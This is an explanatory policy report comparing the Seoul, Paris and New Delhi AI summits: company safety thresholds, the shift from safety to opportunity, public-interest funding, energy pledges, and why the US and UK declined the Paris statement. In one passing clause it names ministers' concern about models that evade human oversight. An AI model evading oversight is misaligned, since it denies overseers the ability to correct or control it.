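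Under the Seoul commitments, each company sets its own risk thresholds and judges whether the remaining risk is low enough to continue. It should set the thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate", but it decides whose advice to take. The home government is that of the country where the company has its headquarters, which is the United States for eleven of the twenty signatories. Other governments have no stated role, even if their citizens would face the danger. The company must also explain how outsiders take part in its assessments "if at all", so a company that involves no outsiders can comply by saying so.

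According to a footnote in the text, it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, which rules out a promise simply to avoid "unacceptable" risk. Companies still set different thresholds. According to METR's comparison of December 2025, Anthropic's threshold for weapons covered help to people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as a first degree in science. Microsoft counted people with a scientific education as "medium-skilled" and had a separate, higher level for help to the low-skilled. Anthropic's threshold also required that the model help people deploy a weapon, while OpenAI's required only that it help create one. A model that helped a science graduate produce a dangerous agent, but not spread it, could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Anthropic's.

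OpenAI has since had to apply its framework in practice. In June 2025 its executives expected successors to its o3 model to reach the "High" biological level, as Fortune (2025) reported. A more serious case came in August 2026, when OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that a new model, Astra, had reached "Critical", the framework's top level, for cyberattacks. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, then reported that the company was revising the framework itself. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level. The Seoul commitments allow companies to change their frameworks if they announce the changes and give their reasons. OpenAI published the threshold and reported against it, as the commitments intended, but it also judged the result itself and was revising the rules that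 would apply next.

Newer rules have only partly reduced companies' freedom to set their own risk thresholds. California now requires large developers to publish frameworks that describe their thresholds, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for measurable risk levels, but companies still set both. The voluntary accord that six American companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is stricter than the Seoul commitments on outside checks. It says an independent auditor should assess whether a company's controls are working, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

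### Innovation and inclusivity join safety

The summit dropped "Safety" from its official title and had a broader agenda than Bletchley's. In his opening remarks, South Korean president Yoon Suk Yeol proposed safety, innovation and inclusiveness as three values for AI, according to MLex's *AI Seoul Summit participants adopt Seoul Declaration, pledge commitment to responsible AI* (2024). In their declaration, the leaders adopted all three as "interrelated goals". *Global leaders adopt Seoul Declaration at AI Seoul Summit*, in South Korea's Maeil Business Newspaper, described the agreement on innovation and inclusiveness, as well as safety, as the summit's biggest achievement.

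The Bletchley Declaration had opened with the benefits of AI, but it treated them mostly as a reason to manage the risks, and its work programme dealt only with safety. In Seoul, the ministers' statement gave innovation and inclusivity their own sections.

Under innovation, the ministers wanted small companies, universities and individuals to have easier access to "AI-related resources", and planned to support the use of AI in manufacturing, logistics and finance. They encouraged developers to use low-power chips and cleaner data centres. Lee Jong-Ho, the South Korean science minister, said that countries would share successful examples of such chips. Inclusivity covered education, the protection of vulnerable groups and the use of more languages and cultures in AI design. It also included helping developing countries build their own skills and take part in decisions about AI. Countries without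 a frontier developer could expect something from the summit in these areas, whereas the company commitments required nothing of them and offered them little beyond protection.

Frontier risk remained a priority even as the agenda widened for the first time. Safety still had the longest chapter in the ministerial statement, with six of the thirteen numbered paragraphs. The chapters on innovation and inclusivity mostly list what ministers "recognize", "seek" or "intend", and neither sets a deadline. The companies' safety frameworks and the proposals on thresholds, by contrast, were both due before the governments met again in Paris.

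## How did the Paris summit turn toward opportunity and public-interest AI?

The promises made in Seoul on safety frameworks and risk thresholds were due at the Paris summit in February 2025, but France had spent almost a year preparing a meeting with a different purpose. It wanted to show what AI could do in hospitals, schools and companies, attract investors, and offer something to countries without a frontier AI developer. The organisers called much of that offer *public-interest AI*, meaning AI built and deployed mainly for collective benefit, including open tools and data that the market undersupplies.

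### An agenda from 2024

President Emmanuel Macron put Anne Bouverot in charge of the summit in March 2024, according to AFNU (2025), the French United Nations association. Bouverot, an engineer and former company executive, had just finished co-chairing a national commission on AI. The commission's report, which the French government published that month, proposed an international fund for AI in the public interest. It also proposed a World AI Organization to evaluate and oversee AI systems, but the Paris summit did not create one.

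In July Bouverot explained on the Washington AI Network's podcast (2024) why the French had replaced "safety" with "action" in the title. She argued that talk of safety concentrated on risks and tended to "prevent people from being on the front foot". After two summits she also wanted to prove that governments were "not just meeting to meet". She opposed another round of voluntary commitments and preferred technical standards, with published results showing how well each company met them.

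Governments at Bletchley had worried about what the most capable models could do. Bouverot argued that chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude were not critical systems, because losing access to one was merely annoying, and that safety procedures belonged in the industries that used them, such as aviation. Her argument holds for a model that breaks down, but it doesn't address a model that works well for somebody who wants to build a weapon, which was one of the two dangers that ministers had described at Seoul.

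She gave that interview on 19 July 2024, more than three months before the American presidential election, and said she did not know who would win. A week later, Axios' *It's time for "concrete action," says Macron's AI expert* (2024) carried the same message in its headline. The new agenda therefore cannot have been a response to Donald Trump's return to office. Diplomats were still editing the text in February 2025, however, so the final wording could have been influenced by his return.

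At a hearing on 5 February, recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 31* (2025), a deputy from the far-right Rassemblement National remarked that the organisers had begun to speak of "efficient" AI shortly after Trump created a department of efficiency. Bouverot answered that her team had chosen the session titles well over two weeks before the hearing, and not for political reasons.

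### Five workstreams

Five envoys worked under Bouverot, each responsible for one subject. According to the *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*, their groups had more than 700 participants and met regularly from the summer of 2024, and there was also a public consultation.

| Workstream | Envoy | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Public-interest AI | Martin Tisné | Shared datasets, open models, citizens' participation |
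| Future of work | Sana de Courcelles | Measuring AI's effects on jobs, training, talks between employers and unions |
| Innovation and culture | Roxanne Varza | Faster adoption of AI, copyright, reliable news |
| Trust in AI | Guillaume Poupard | Cybersecurity, malicious use, manipulation of information, existing voluntary commitments |
| Global governance | Henri Verdier | Coordinating existing initiatives and including absent countries |

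The safety agenda of the earlier summits continued mainly under the theme of "trust". Neuillé (2025) observed in *From Safety To Action* that safety was no longer the central pillar of the event. Poupard's group was still meant to produce results on serious risks from malicious use and to review the commitments companies had made at the earlier summits. The organisers also planned an exercise for the last day in which 250 to 300 AI developers and security experts would work through simulated cyber crises.

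The governance group met for seven months. *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, by the group's co-chairs, Singh and Verdier, lists 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations among the members. India co-chaired the whole summit, so one of the group's co-chairs, Abhishek Singh, came from its technology ministry. The members tried to agree on what AI governance should cover before anybody designed new rules or institutions. They counted regulation, codes of conduct, open standards and shared good practice as governance, and concluded that public infrastructure and skills mattered as much as agreed texts. They did not settle how different countries' standards could work together.

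The group also collected descriptions of existing governance initiatives from the bodies that ran them. The rapporteurs did not publish these descriptions because they decided they had neither the capacity nor the legitimacy to verify them. A draft of the summit text dated 7 February, the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), credited participants with having "worked towards a mapping" of AI governance. Before the summit ended, that sentence was replaced with one in which the signatories only took note of discussions in other forums.

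### The text of the Paris statement

The statement, which the United States and the United Kingdom declined to endorse, is short and covers a great deal. In the final AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), the signatories affirmed six priorities:

- wider access to AI, to reduce digital divides
- AI that is open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy
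- innovation, while avoiding market concentration
- uses of AI that improve work and labour markets
- AI that is sustainable for people and the planet
- better coordination of international governance

The signatories gave openness a prominent place and wanted technical solutions to focus on *open models*, whose developers publish the weights so that others can run and adapt them. They added "in compliance with countries frameworks", so a government can still restrict open models. The focus on openness suited France, where Mistral had built its business on such models. Bouverot told the French deputies that France was relying on open source and its own talent to respond to the United States and China.

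The text is milder on market concentration than the organisers' press kit, which describes "excessive concentration" of the AI market in the hands of a few private companies. The signatories named no company and proposed no competition measure. They also supported a network of observatories to study how AI changes jobs. A separate statement covered sharing productivity gains fairly, protecting workers' rights and preventing bias in hiring, according to *World Powers Move to Lighten AI Regulation*, an article from the online education company DeepLearning.AI.

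The signatories also claimed to have discussed AI and energy "at a Summit for the first time". Ministers at Seoul had already encouraged low-power chips and cleaner data centres, but far more time was spent on the subject at the Paris summit than at earlier ones.

The Paris statement covers safety in one short paragraph near the end. The signatories accept that the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety", praise the Bletchley and Seoul summits, and "note" the voluntary commitments made there. They promise to keep addressing risks to the integrity of information and to continue work on transparency. They do not repeat Bletchley's warning of catastrophic harm, or Seoul's concern with biological weapons and models that evade human oversight. The statement also does not contain the word "threshold", although ministers at Seoul had hoped to have proposals on severe-risk thresholds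 ready for Paris.

The signatories mentioned neither the first full International AI Safety Report nor any safety institute. These omissions are odd because work on safety had continued. The report, by 96 experts, came out shortly before the summit, and *What were the outcomes of the Paris AI Action Summit?*, by the British technology industry association techUK, lists it first among the results. France had also just announced its own safety institute, INESIA.

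### Current AI

The largest new body was Current AI, a foundation that makes grants for public-interest AI. Current AI's *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025) announced it on 11 February with $400 million from the French government, Google, the software company Salesforce and several foundations, including Ford and MacArthur. France provided €100 million, roughly a quarter of the total. Chile, Finland, Germany, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria, Slovenia and Switzerland joined France as country partners. The Paris statement lists India among the founding members of the public-interest platform, but Current AI's own list does not.

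Tisné, the founder of Current AI, said in *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation* (Kahn, 2025) that the main obstacle to AI for public purposes was a lack of data. Much of the information that could help researchers cure cancer, for example, is not on the internet. Governments hold some of it in forms that outsiders cannot easily use, and could create more. The foundation would pay for such datasets, while protecting people's privacy, and for small models designed for particular tasks, which use less energy and are easier to check for bias. It would also fund open-source software and audits of AI systems.

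Macron described the foundation more broadly, as a source of computing power and infrastructure as well as data. Those cost much more to build than a dataset costs to publish, and $400 million would not buy much of either. The foundation's own target is $2.5 billion over five years, and the money announced in Paris was 16 per cent of that. At the hearing a few days before the launch, the committee's chairman had spoken of a foundation endowed with €2.5 billion over the same period.

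The sponsors had interests of their own. Tisné was the French envoy for public-interest AI and also ran the AI Collaborative, one of the foundation's main funders. Google helped pay for a project that France had justified partly as a response to the dominance of a few private companies. These interests make it important who chooses the projects, though they don't show that the grants serve the wrong people.

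Current AI began spending slowly. It awarded its first grants in June 2026, sixteen months after the summit, according to The Next Web's *A $400M nonprofit backed by France and DeepMind*. The grants totalled $3.2 million, less than one per cent of the original pledge, and went to four organisations in Kenya, Lebanon and the Brazilian Amazon. The projects include datasets for more than 50 African languages, tools that keep Indigenous communities' data inside their territory, and software for auditing AI systems. Total commitments were still only a little over $400 million.

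The foundation also worked with the Indian government's language unit to develop Suno Sutra, a pocket-sized device that runs AI in 22 Indian languages without an internet connection. In July 2026 it launched Alpha Chat, an open-source chatbot that ten organisations built in seven weeks. Ayah Bdeir, the chief executive, rejected the size of the grants as the right measure, calling scale "the Big Tech paradigm". Her point is fair for a language that commercial developers neglect, where a modest dataset can make a large difference, but it is less convincing for a foundation that describes itself as a public alternative to the largest AI companies.

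### Energy and weapons

The energy observatory belongs to the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body with a permanent staff, so its survival does not depend on the next summit host. Fatih Birol, the agency's director, announced in Paris that it would open on 10 April 2025, according to Climate Action's *Leaders from Government, Business and International Organisations make Commitment to Sustainable AI* (2025). Its job is to gather data on AI's electricity use worldwide and to track how energy companies use AI. Reliable figures mattered to the organisers because they were citing a forecast that the AI sector would need ten times as much energy in 2026 as in 2023.

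The Coalition for Environmentally Sustainable AI is a looser arrangement, led by France, the UN Environment Programme and the UN's International Telecommunication Union. techUK counted 91 partners. Ten countries supported it, including the United Kingdom. Bouverot told the deputies that the coalition would promote models and hardware that use less energy and measure AI's impact, from data centres down to individual queries. CSIS found no substantial commitments in the summit's environmental work. A year later, in Hindustan Times' *Benefits should be equal, not for a few*, Bouverot counted the coalition's launch among the summit's important achievements.

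A separate declaration covered military AI, because the main statement applied only to civil uses. Supporters of this declaration called for restrictions on fully autonomous military systems and for human oversight in warfare. Only 26 of about 60 countries accepted it, including Bulgaria, Chile, Greece, Italy, Malta and Portugal, while the United States and the United Kingdom did not.

### What the €109 billion counts

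France announced during the summit that it had secured commitments to invest more than €109 billion in AI over the next few years. This is the total that investors said they would put into France, not a public budget, although the DeepLearning.AI article says France itself "pledged" it for research, start-ups and infrastructure. The French state had spent about €2.5 billion on its AI strategy since 2018, and even Bouverot's commission had asked for only €5 billion of public money a year for five years. The commitments also do not guarantee that data centres will be built, because companies can delay, reduce or drop projects.

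Electricity was France's main attraction. About 93 per cent of the country's power in 2023 came from low-carbon sources, mostly nuclear, and its net exports reached a record 89 terawatt-hours in 2024. The government set aside one gigawatt of nuclear power for AI, of which 250 megawatts should be available by 2027. It was also preparing a law to give large data centres faster planning permission and grid connections. In his speech on 10 February, Macron answered Trump's "drill, baby, drill" with "plug, baby, plug". The organisers were asking the industry to use less energy while inviting it to bring its large data centres to France. Low-carbon power reduces that conflict, but data centres still compete with other users for electricity.

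The next day, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, presented a still larger figure of €200 billion for the European Union, with €150 billion promised by companies and investors and €50 billion from a new Commission initiative. France went on collecting pledges. In June 2026, when France hosted the G7, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *France hosts the G7 with an AI pitch* that the Japanese investor SoftBank planned data centres worth up to €75 billion, and that pledges from Choose France, the government's annual investment event, totalled €93 billion.

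### Missed opportunity or overdue correction?

Many civil society organisations that had welcomed Bletchley were extremely disappointed by Paris, according to CSIS. The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, urged countries not to sign the statement because it was vague and unambitious. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the summit a "missed opportunity". Critics mainly argued that governments discussed safeguards less than they had at Bletchley, even though frontier models had since become much more capable and the need for such discussion had grown. Debates about loss of human control took place mostly at side events, where Yoshua Bengio presented the International AI Safety Report. CSIS also noted that many companies had kept their Seoul promise to publish a safety framework, but none presented theirs at the summit. Some European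 officials were considering asking for the series to end.

Defenders of the Paris summit answered that the earlier meetings had neglected most of the world. According to the press kit, only seven countries took part in all the main international initiatives on AI, while 119 took part in none. A government in that second group may find a dataset in its own language more useful than a threshold for models it cannot build. Bouverot later credited Paris with the first global conversation about AI's energy use. The summit also had a workstream on jobs, which partly addressed the trade unions' complaint before Bletchley. The DeepLearning.AI article went further and welcomed the turn away from "unrealistic risks" towards economic growth, security, misuse and bias.

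The defenders are right about the needs, but governments could have addressed them without dropping the subject of severe risks. The statement listed six priorities and could have included a sentence on severe-risk thresholds. The claim that the risks were unrealistic has also become harder to defend, since OpenAI itself placed a model at its highest danger level for cyberattacks in September 2026.

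Macron returned to the subject on 9 November 2026, when his office published the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), on making advanced AI safe as well as useful and widely available. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral had signed it and promised mechanisms for shutting their systems down. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the call was too weak.

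## Why did the United States and the United Kingdom not sign in Paris?

The two governments gave nearly opposite reasons for not signing the Paris statement. Vice President JD Vance argued in his summit speech for less regulation of AI and less talk of safety. The British government complained that the statement was too vague about global governance and avoided difficult questions about national security.

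### Vance's speech

Vance spoke at the Grand Palais on 11 February 2025, during his first trip abroad as vice president. According to Roll Call's transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he told the other leaders that he had not come to talk about AI safety, "the title of the conference a couple of years ago", but about "AI opportunity". He said that American AI would remain the "gold standard" and the United States the preferred partner of other countries, and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He also said that American AI would stay free of ideological bias, would not become a tool of censorship, and would make workers more productive instead of replacing them.

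Part of his case against safety rules concerned competition. He argued that the people who demand regulation most loudly are often those who already lead the market, so when a "massive incumbent" asks for safety rules, governments should ask who would benefit. It is fair to ask this about any rule that a large company supports, but the danger may be real whoever benefits. Tasioulas, Cofone and Green added in *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance* that anybody who took fair competition seriously would also enforce antitrust law against the largest technology companies, and they doubted that the Trump administration would.

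Vance also thought leaders were worrying about the wrong problem. He said that AI needs reliable electricity and chip factories, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would provide neither. He accused friendly countries of losing their industry and driving dependable power off their grids.

Vance gave two European Union laws as examples of bad regulation. He said the Digital Services Act, which covers online content, made American companies police "so-called misinformation", and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers personal data, imposed such high legal costs on small firms that some blocked European users. He had heard that some governments were thinking of "tightening the screws" on American technology companies, and warned that America "cannot and will not accept that". He still wanted "international regulatory regimes" that would help people create AI technology,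 and he invited other countries to follow the American model.

Before ending his speech with American workers, Vance warned about authoritarian states. He did not name China, but he spoke of cheap, subsidised surveillance cameras and 5G equipment, and said that working with the governments behind them meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". China's vice-premier, Zhang Guoqing, was sitting a few yards away, according to the Irish Examiner's *US and UK refuse to sign Paris summit declaration on 'inclusive' AI*. *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* (Hallam, 2025) notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a free reasoning model the month before, and that the share price of the American chipmaker Nvidia had dropped by 17 per cent.

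### The American objections to the text

None of Vance's four points was about the Paris statement itself. The more specific American objections come from reports that do not name an official. CSIS wrote that the United States "reportedly chafed" at the emphasis on multilateralism and at the references to inclusivity, diversity and environmental challenges. The Press Association, in LBC's *Refusal to sign AI declaration was 'based on what's best for British* (2025), mentioned reports that the United States was concerned about the document's wording, which included "open", "inclusive", "transparent" and "sustainable".

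These reports are plausible because the passages are easy to find in the statement. "Inclusive" and "sustainable" are in its title. In the copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada, the signatories also called for a global reflection on AI that would include gender equality and linguistic diversity. They acknowledged the work of the United Nations, UNESCO, the OECD and several other bodies, and reaffirmed their commitment to start two new UN processes, a Global Dialogue on AI governance and an international scientific panel. They also promised to keep addressing the risks AI poses to "information integrity". The reports do not list that phrase, but a government that objects to policing misinformation would have had reason to dislike it.

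Vance could have accepted other parts of the statement. Its priorities on jobs and market concentration were close to his own points about workers and incumbents. CSIS thought the Trump administration clearly agreed with Macron's decision to stress opportunity and investment over risk. In his closing address, given after Vance had left, Macron promised to cut red tape, though he also defended regulation as a way to keep the public's trust.

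China's signature is also unlikely to have been decisive, despite the warning in the speech. The United States endorsed the Bletchley Declaration under President Biden and the New Delhi declaration under President Trump, and China endorsed both.

### The British explanation

At first, the prime minister's spokesman said just that Britain would "only ever sign up to initiatives that are in UK national interests". Later that day, LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns* (2025) reported that the government felt the declaration lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security and the challenge AI poses to it". The spokesman also said the text did not reflect British policy on "opportunity and security".

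Ministers gave Parliament much the same explanation for the next five months. Lord Vallance repeated the two objections in a written answer on 26 February and said that Britain agreed with much of the text (Vallance, 2025). Feryal Clark, the minister responsible for AI, gave slightly more detail about the negotiations in another written answer on 7 March. She wrote that Britain had "worked hard" to obtain wording that balanced opportunity with security, but could not reach agreement on every part (Clark, 2025).

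In April the Liberal Democrat peer Baroness Kramer asked which words the government had wanted removed. Vallance did not answer in the chamber but offered to write to her with "the precise details", according to Parallel Parliament's *AI* (2025). In July Baroness Twycross, the minister for gambling and heritage, wrote to another peer, Lord Effingham. Her letter repeated the February explanation almost word for word and did not identify any words either (Twycross, 2025).

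Both objections describe the text accurately. On governance, the AI Action Summit statement contains few commitments beyond further dialogue and a scientific panel. It does not mention national security and covers only civil uses. Britain may have wanted something closer to the Bletchley Declaration, which expressed concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology, although no minister said so. But Britain was content with vague language and the omission of military AI when it hosted the Bletchley summit.

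Outside experts struggled to work out what the British government disliked. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found it "difficult to pinpoint" the disagreement, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Carroll (2025), in *Why the UK didn't sign up to global AI agreement*, took the government to mean that the text was too weak, and linked its objection to worries about hackers, bioweapons and loss of control. The government had spoken of national security but had not mentioned any of those dangers. Stuart Russell, who was in Paris, also found the text too weak on safety and called its promise of an "open and inclusive process" meaningless, but he was giving his own view.

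### Did London follow Washington?

The competing explanation, that Britain had followed the United States, was already circulating before the summit ended. The Independent's *UK and US have refused to sign 'inclusive' AI declaration at summit* referred to reports that Britain would stay out after the United States had raised concerns about the wording. The government denied any connection. "This isn't about the US," a Downing Street spokesman insisted, and when Sky News asked Alex Norris, the communities minister, the next morning whether Britain had sided with the new administration, he answered "No". Starmer's spokesman also said that they were "not aware of the US reasons or position". That is hard to believe, because the government was negotiating the same text and the press at the summit was already discussing the American objections.

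Britain had a motive to side with the United States. Trump had just decided to put tariffs on imported steel and aluminium, and the BBC understood that London would not retaliate immediately because it wanted good relations with Washington as well as closer ties with the EU. UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, cautiously welcomed the refusal to sign, partly because it kept open opportunities "to work closely with our US partners". Tasioulas and colleagues, who cited no inside evidence, concluded that the decision appeared to reflect both alignment with the United States and an older British preference for lighter regulation than the EU's.

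The other agreements Britain signed in Paris are the best evidence for the government's side. Britain joined the coalition for environmentally sustainable AI and backed a statement on cybersecurity, and Clark said that it also signed an agreement on AI's effects on the workforce. Britain would hardly have joined the coalition if it had shared the reported American dislike of environmental language, so the two governments differed on at least part of the agenda.

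Britain could still have followed the American lead on the main statement to please an ally, without sharing its objections. The smaller agreements attracted far less attention than the list of signatories. Britain probably had real reservations about the text, as Clark's account of the negotiations suggests, but they seem too mild to explain by themselves why it broke with France, Germany, Japan and Canada. The American refusal made that break much easier, and perhaps attractive.

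### What the refusals changed

The refusals had little practical effect. The statement was not binding, so neither country avoided any obligations by not signing, and the projects announced in Paris did not depend on their signatures. Vallance and Clark both promised that Britain would be an "active and eager participant" in future summits. The safety promises that companies had made at Seoul remained in place.

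The political loss was greater. The United Kingdom, which had started the series, and the United States, which had most of the frontier developers, were now outside the common text, while China, which had stayed out of the Seoul texts, had endorsed it. As a result, no text endorsed by governments in Paris represented all the leading AI powers. Tasioulas and colleagues thought the two refusals were perhaps more significant than the declaration itself, because they showed that the leading democracies had no common approach to regulation.

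Andrew Dudfield, head of AI at the fact-checking charity Full Fact, said that by not signing, the British government risked "undercutting its hard-won credibility" on safe and trustworthy AI. The criticism is slightly odd because the Paris statement contained little on safety, but Britain had declined to support even that and had not published the stronger wording it wanted.

### Why both countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration

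A year later the United States and the United Kingdom both endorsed the New Delhi declaration. The copy from India's Ministry of External Affairs shows that the passages that matter most for their decisions are quite different from those in the Paris statement.

| Subject | Paris statement, February 2025 | New Delhi declaration, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Global governance | "Governance" appears five times; one priority is better international coordination of it | The word does not appear; countries will cooperate "while respecting national sovereignty" |
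| United Nations | Signatories reaffirm their commitment to a UN dialogue and a scientific panel | Only a general reference to "existing international and other initiatives" |
| Environment | AI should be "sustainable for people and the planet" | AI systems should be "energy efficient" |
| Inclusion and rights | "Inclusive" AI, human rights, gender equality, linguistic diversity | None of these terms; wider access to AI and its benefits |
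| Safety and security | "Trust and Safety", with praise for Bletchley and Seoul | "Secure, trustworthy and robust AI", with "industry-led voluntary measures" |

The new wording is probably enough to explain why the United States endorsed the declaration. Nearly everything it had reportedly disliked in Paris was gone. Energy remained, but mainly as a matter of efficiency and cost, and the support for "policy frameworks that enable innovation" was close to what Vance had demanded. The word "voluntary" had appeared once in the Paris statement, to describe companies' earlier promises, but now applied to most of the new initiatives. The United States could accept all this without accepting any form of global governance of AI, so its endorsement does not show that it had changed its mind.

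The British endorsement is harder to reconcile with the reasons given in 2025. The New Delhi text offers no clarity on global governance. On security, the endorsers noted that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important", which does little to address the harder questions about national security. If these objections decided Britain's position in Paris, they applied more strongly in New Delhi. Britain could argue that a less ambitious text needs less precision. A simpler explanation is that Britain could now join its European partners without breaking with the United States.

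Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, gave evidence to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights on 25 February 2026, just after returning from New Delhi (*Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026). Lord Rook asked him about rumours that Britain's pursuit of a technology deal with the United States was weakening its ties with other countries. Narayan called the United States "a very key ally" but said that he had also met the Australian, French and Norwegian ministers in India. Britain had helped to launch the new International AI Safety Report there with Yoshua Bengio, so it had not abandoned AI safety. But Narayan also described the move from "abstract, very long-term questions" at Bletchley to present harms, such as those to children, as "a very helpful shift". His support for that shift makes it harder to argue that Britain declined to sign the Paris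 statement because it wanted stronger language on catastrophic risk.

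## What was the New Delhi summit for, and what did it produce?

India was the first developing country to host one of the summits, and Narendra Modi's government wanted to change how the series measured success. It asked what AI was already doing for farmers, patients and students, and how projects that worked in one country could spread to others. *India Prepares for February 2026 AI Impact Summit*, published by the Indian defence think tank IDSA, described the change as a move from "declaratory, aspirational frameworks" to implementation and impact.

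The government also wanted to speak for developing countries and to attract money for data centres. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie India collection, describes India's position as a "third way" between the major AI powers. Varsha Radhakrishnan argues in CPPR's *India AI Summit* that India was closer to the United States than to the European Union, because it stressed opportunity over risk and did not promote binding rules. On 20 February India also joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance to secure supplies of chips and critical minerals.

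The organisers usually called their goal "diffusion", meaning the spread of AI through a society. *India the Olympics of AI*, from Harvard University's Ash Center, points out that governments struggle to define it. Diffusion could mean the number of people with AI tools, the number of local entrepreneurs who build on them, or the share of the economy that uses AI. A government that wants to know whether anybody is better off would need other figures as well.

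### A leaders' meeting inside a trade fair

The programme had one "mantra" (impact), three "sutras", or principles (people, planet and progress), and seven "chakras", each with its own working group. Preparations began in 2025, when experts met to suggest ideas for the groups' first drafts, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Global Technology Summit Innovation Dialogue 2025 Report*. A government could join one group's project and ignore another's. CPPR considers this flexibility an advantage for a developing host, since nearly 100 countries could take part without agreeing on a single binding text.

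The diplomatic part of the week was short. On 19 February Modi formally opened the summit, the leaders held their plenary, and he chaired the round table of chief executives. The exhibition filled ten pavilions and was open to the public on the first days. Jett and Perlo (2026), in *India's AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos*, reported more than 250,000 registrations. The Asia Group, a consultancy, put attendance above 500,000 in *The Big Picture* (2026), and Singh and colleagues put it at about 600,000. China sent few people, partly because the summit fell in Lunar New Year week.

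The organisers could not cope with the crowds. Visitors complained of long queues, visa problems and road closures for official motorcades, and some delegates missed panels they were due to speak on. On 19 February the organisers restricted entry at short notice, apparently for security. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic then spoke to a hall that was more than half empty, according to *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says* (Perrigo, 2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, cancelled at the last minute.

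An Indian university reportedly had to leave the exhibition after a staff member presented a Chinese robot dog as the university's own work. The opposition Congress party pointed out that the information technology minister had shared the claim online and then deleted the post. This was the most embarrassing episode of the summit for a government that wanted to advertise Indian technology.

### The declaration, theme by theme

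The declaration has a short section on each of the seven themes. In each one, governments describe a goal in general terms and then respond to one or two projects from the working groups. The verbs in the last column come from the copy published by India's Ministry of External Affairs.

| Theme | What the endorsers agree on | Project | Operative words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratising AI resources | Countries need affordable AI resources and good internet connections | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI | "take note of" |
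| Economic growth and social good | Open-source applications, "where appropriate", can help useful projects grow | Global AI Impact Commons | "take note of" |
| Secure and trusted AI | Security matters, as do companies' voluntary measures and policies that enable innovation | Trusted AI Commons and a guidance note | "recognize the development of" |
| Science | Better access to research infrastructure would help scientists use AI | International Network of AI for Science Institutions | "take note of" |
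| Access for social empowerment | Collaboration can help people use AI to obtain information and services | A platform for sharing knowledge and practices | "take note of the development of" |
| Human capital | Workers, officials and the public need AI skills | Principles for reskilling and a workforce playbook | "take note of" |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | AI needs growing amounts of energy and natural resources, so systems should be energy efficient | Principles on efficient AI and an infrastructure playbook | The principles "would guide us"; governments "take note of" the playbook |

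Governments only "take note of" seven of the ten projects. They speak most warmly of the principles on efficient AI, which "would guide us", but these are also voluntary. The endorsers also promise to "work to foster shared understanding" of how AI could serve humanity. They set no deadlines or targets for any of the seven themes, although the summit was supposed to make benefits measurable.

The word "safety" does not appear in the declaration. India called its working group "Safe and Trusted AI", but the matching section of the declaration is titled "Secure and Trusted AI". Singh and colleagues noticed the omission and counted 15 references to AI safety in the Bletchley Declaration and six in the Paris statement. The change of word matters because *security* usually means protection against attackers, while a system can be unsafe without any attacker. The endorsers also want AI to be "trustworthy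 and robust", which could cover some failures that don't involve an attacker, but they do not name any.

Officials had settled this wording before the summit opened. On 10 February the Council's secretariat sent EU delegations a revised draft, the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026). The final text differs only in small corrections to spelling, grammar and punctuation, such as "work to foster" for "work to fostering", and in omitting a blank left for the number of countries. No theme, project or operative verb changed, so any bargaining over substance took place before 10 February.

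*India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the declaration came out late on Saturday 21 February, though many people had expected it on Friday. The organisers probably spent the extra time collecting endorsements. On the Friday, Ashwini Vaishnaw, the information technology minister, had expected at least 70. By Saturday, 86 countries and two organisations had endorsed the declaration, and by 31 May the total had risen to 90 countries and two organisations. Russia and Ukraine are both on the list, as are Iran and Israel.

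### Which of the initiatives exist?

The Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI is a voluntary framework for widening access to resources developers need, such as computing power, datasets and open models. "Democratic" here means widely shared. The Statesman's *India AI Summit pushes 'democratic diffusion' of technology* contrasts this with the concentration of resources. The charter exists as a document, and IndiaAI, the Indian government's AI programme, includes it in *Key Outcomes*, but the declaration does not make anyone responsible for carrying it out.

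Some accounts exaggerate the charter's support and its force. The Ash Center wrote that the declaration's signatories had endorsed the charter, but most of them had only taken note of it. CPPR counted 22 countries that supported the charter, and Singh and colleagues later counted 25 countries and international organisations. The Asia Group said the charter commits nations to expand affordable access, but the declaration calls it "voluntary and non-binding".

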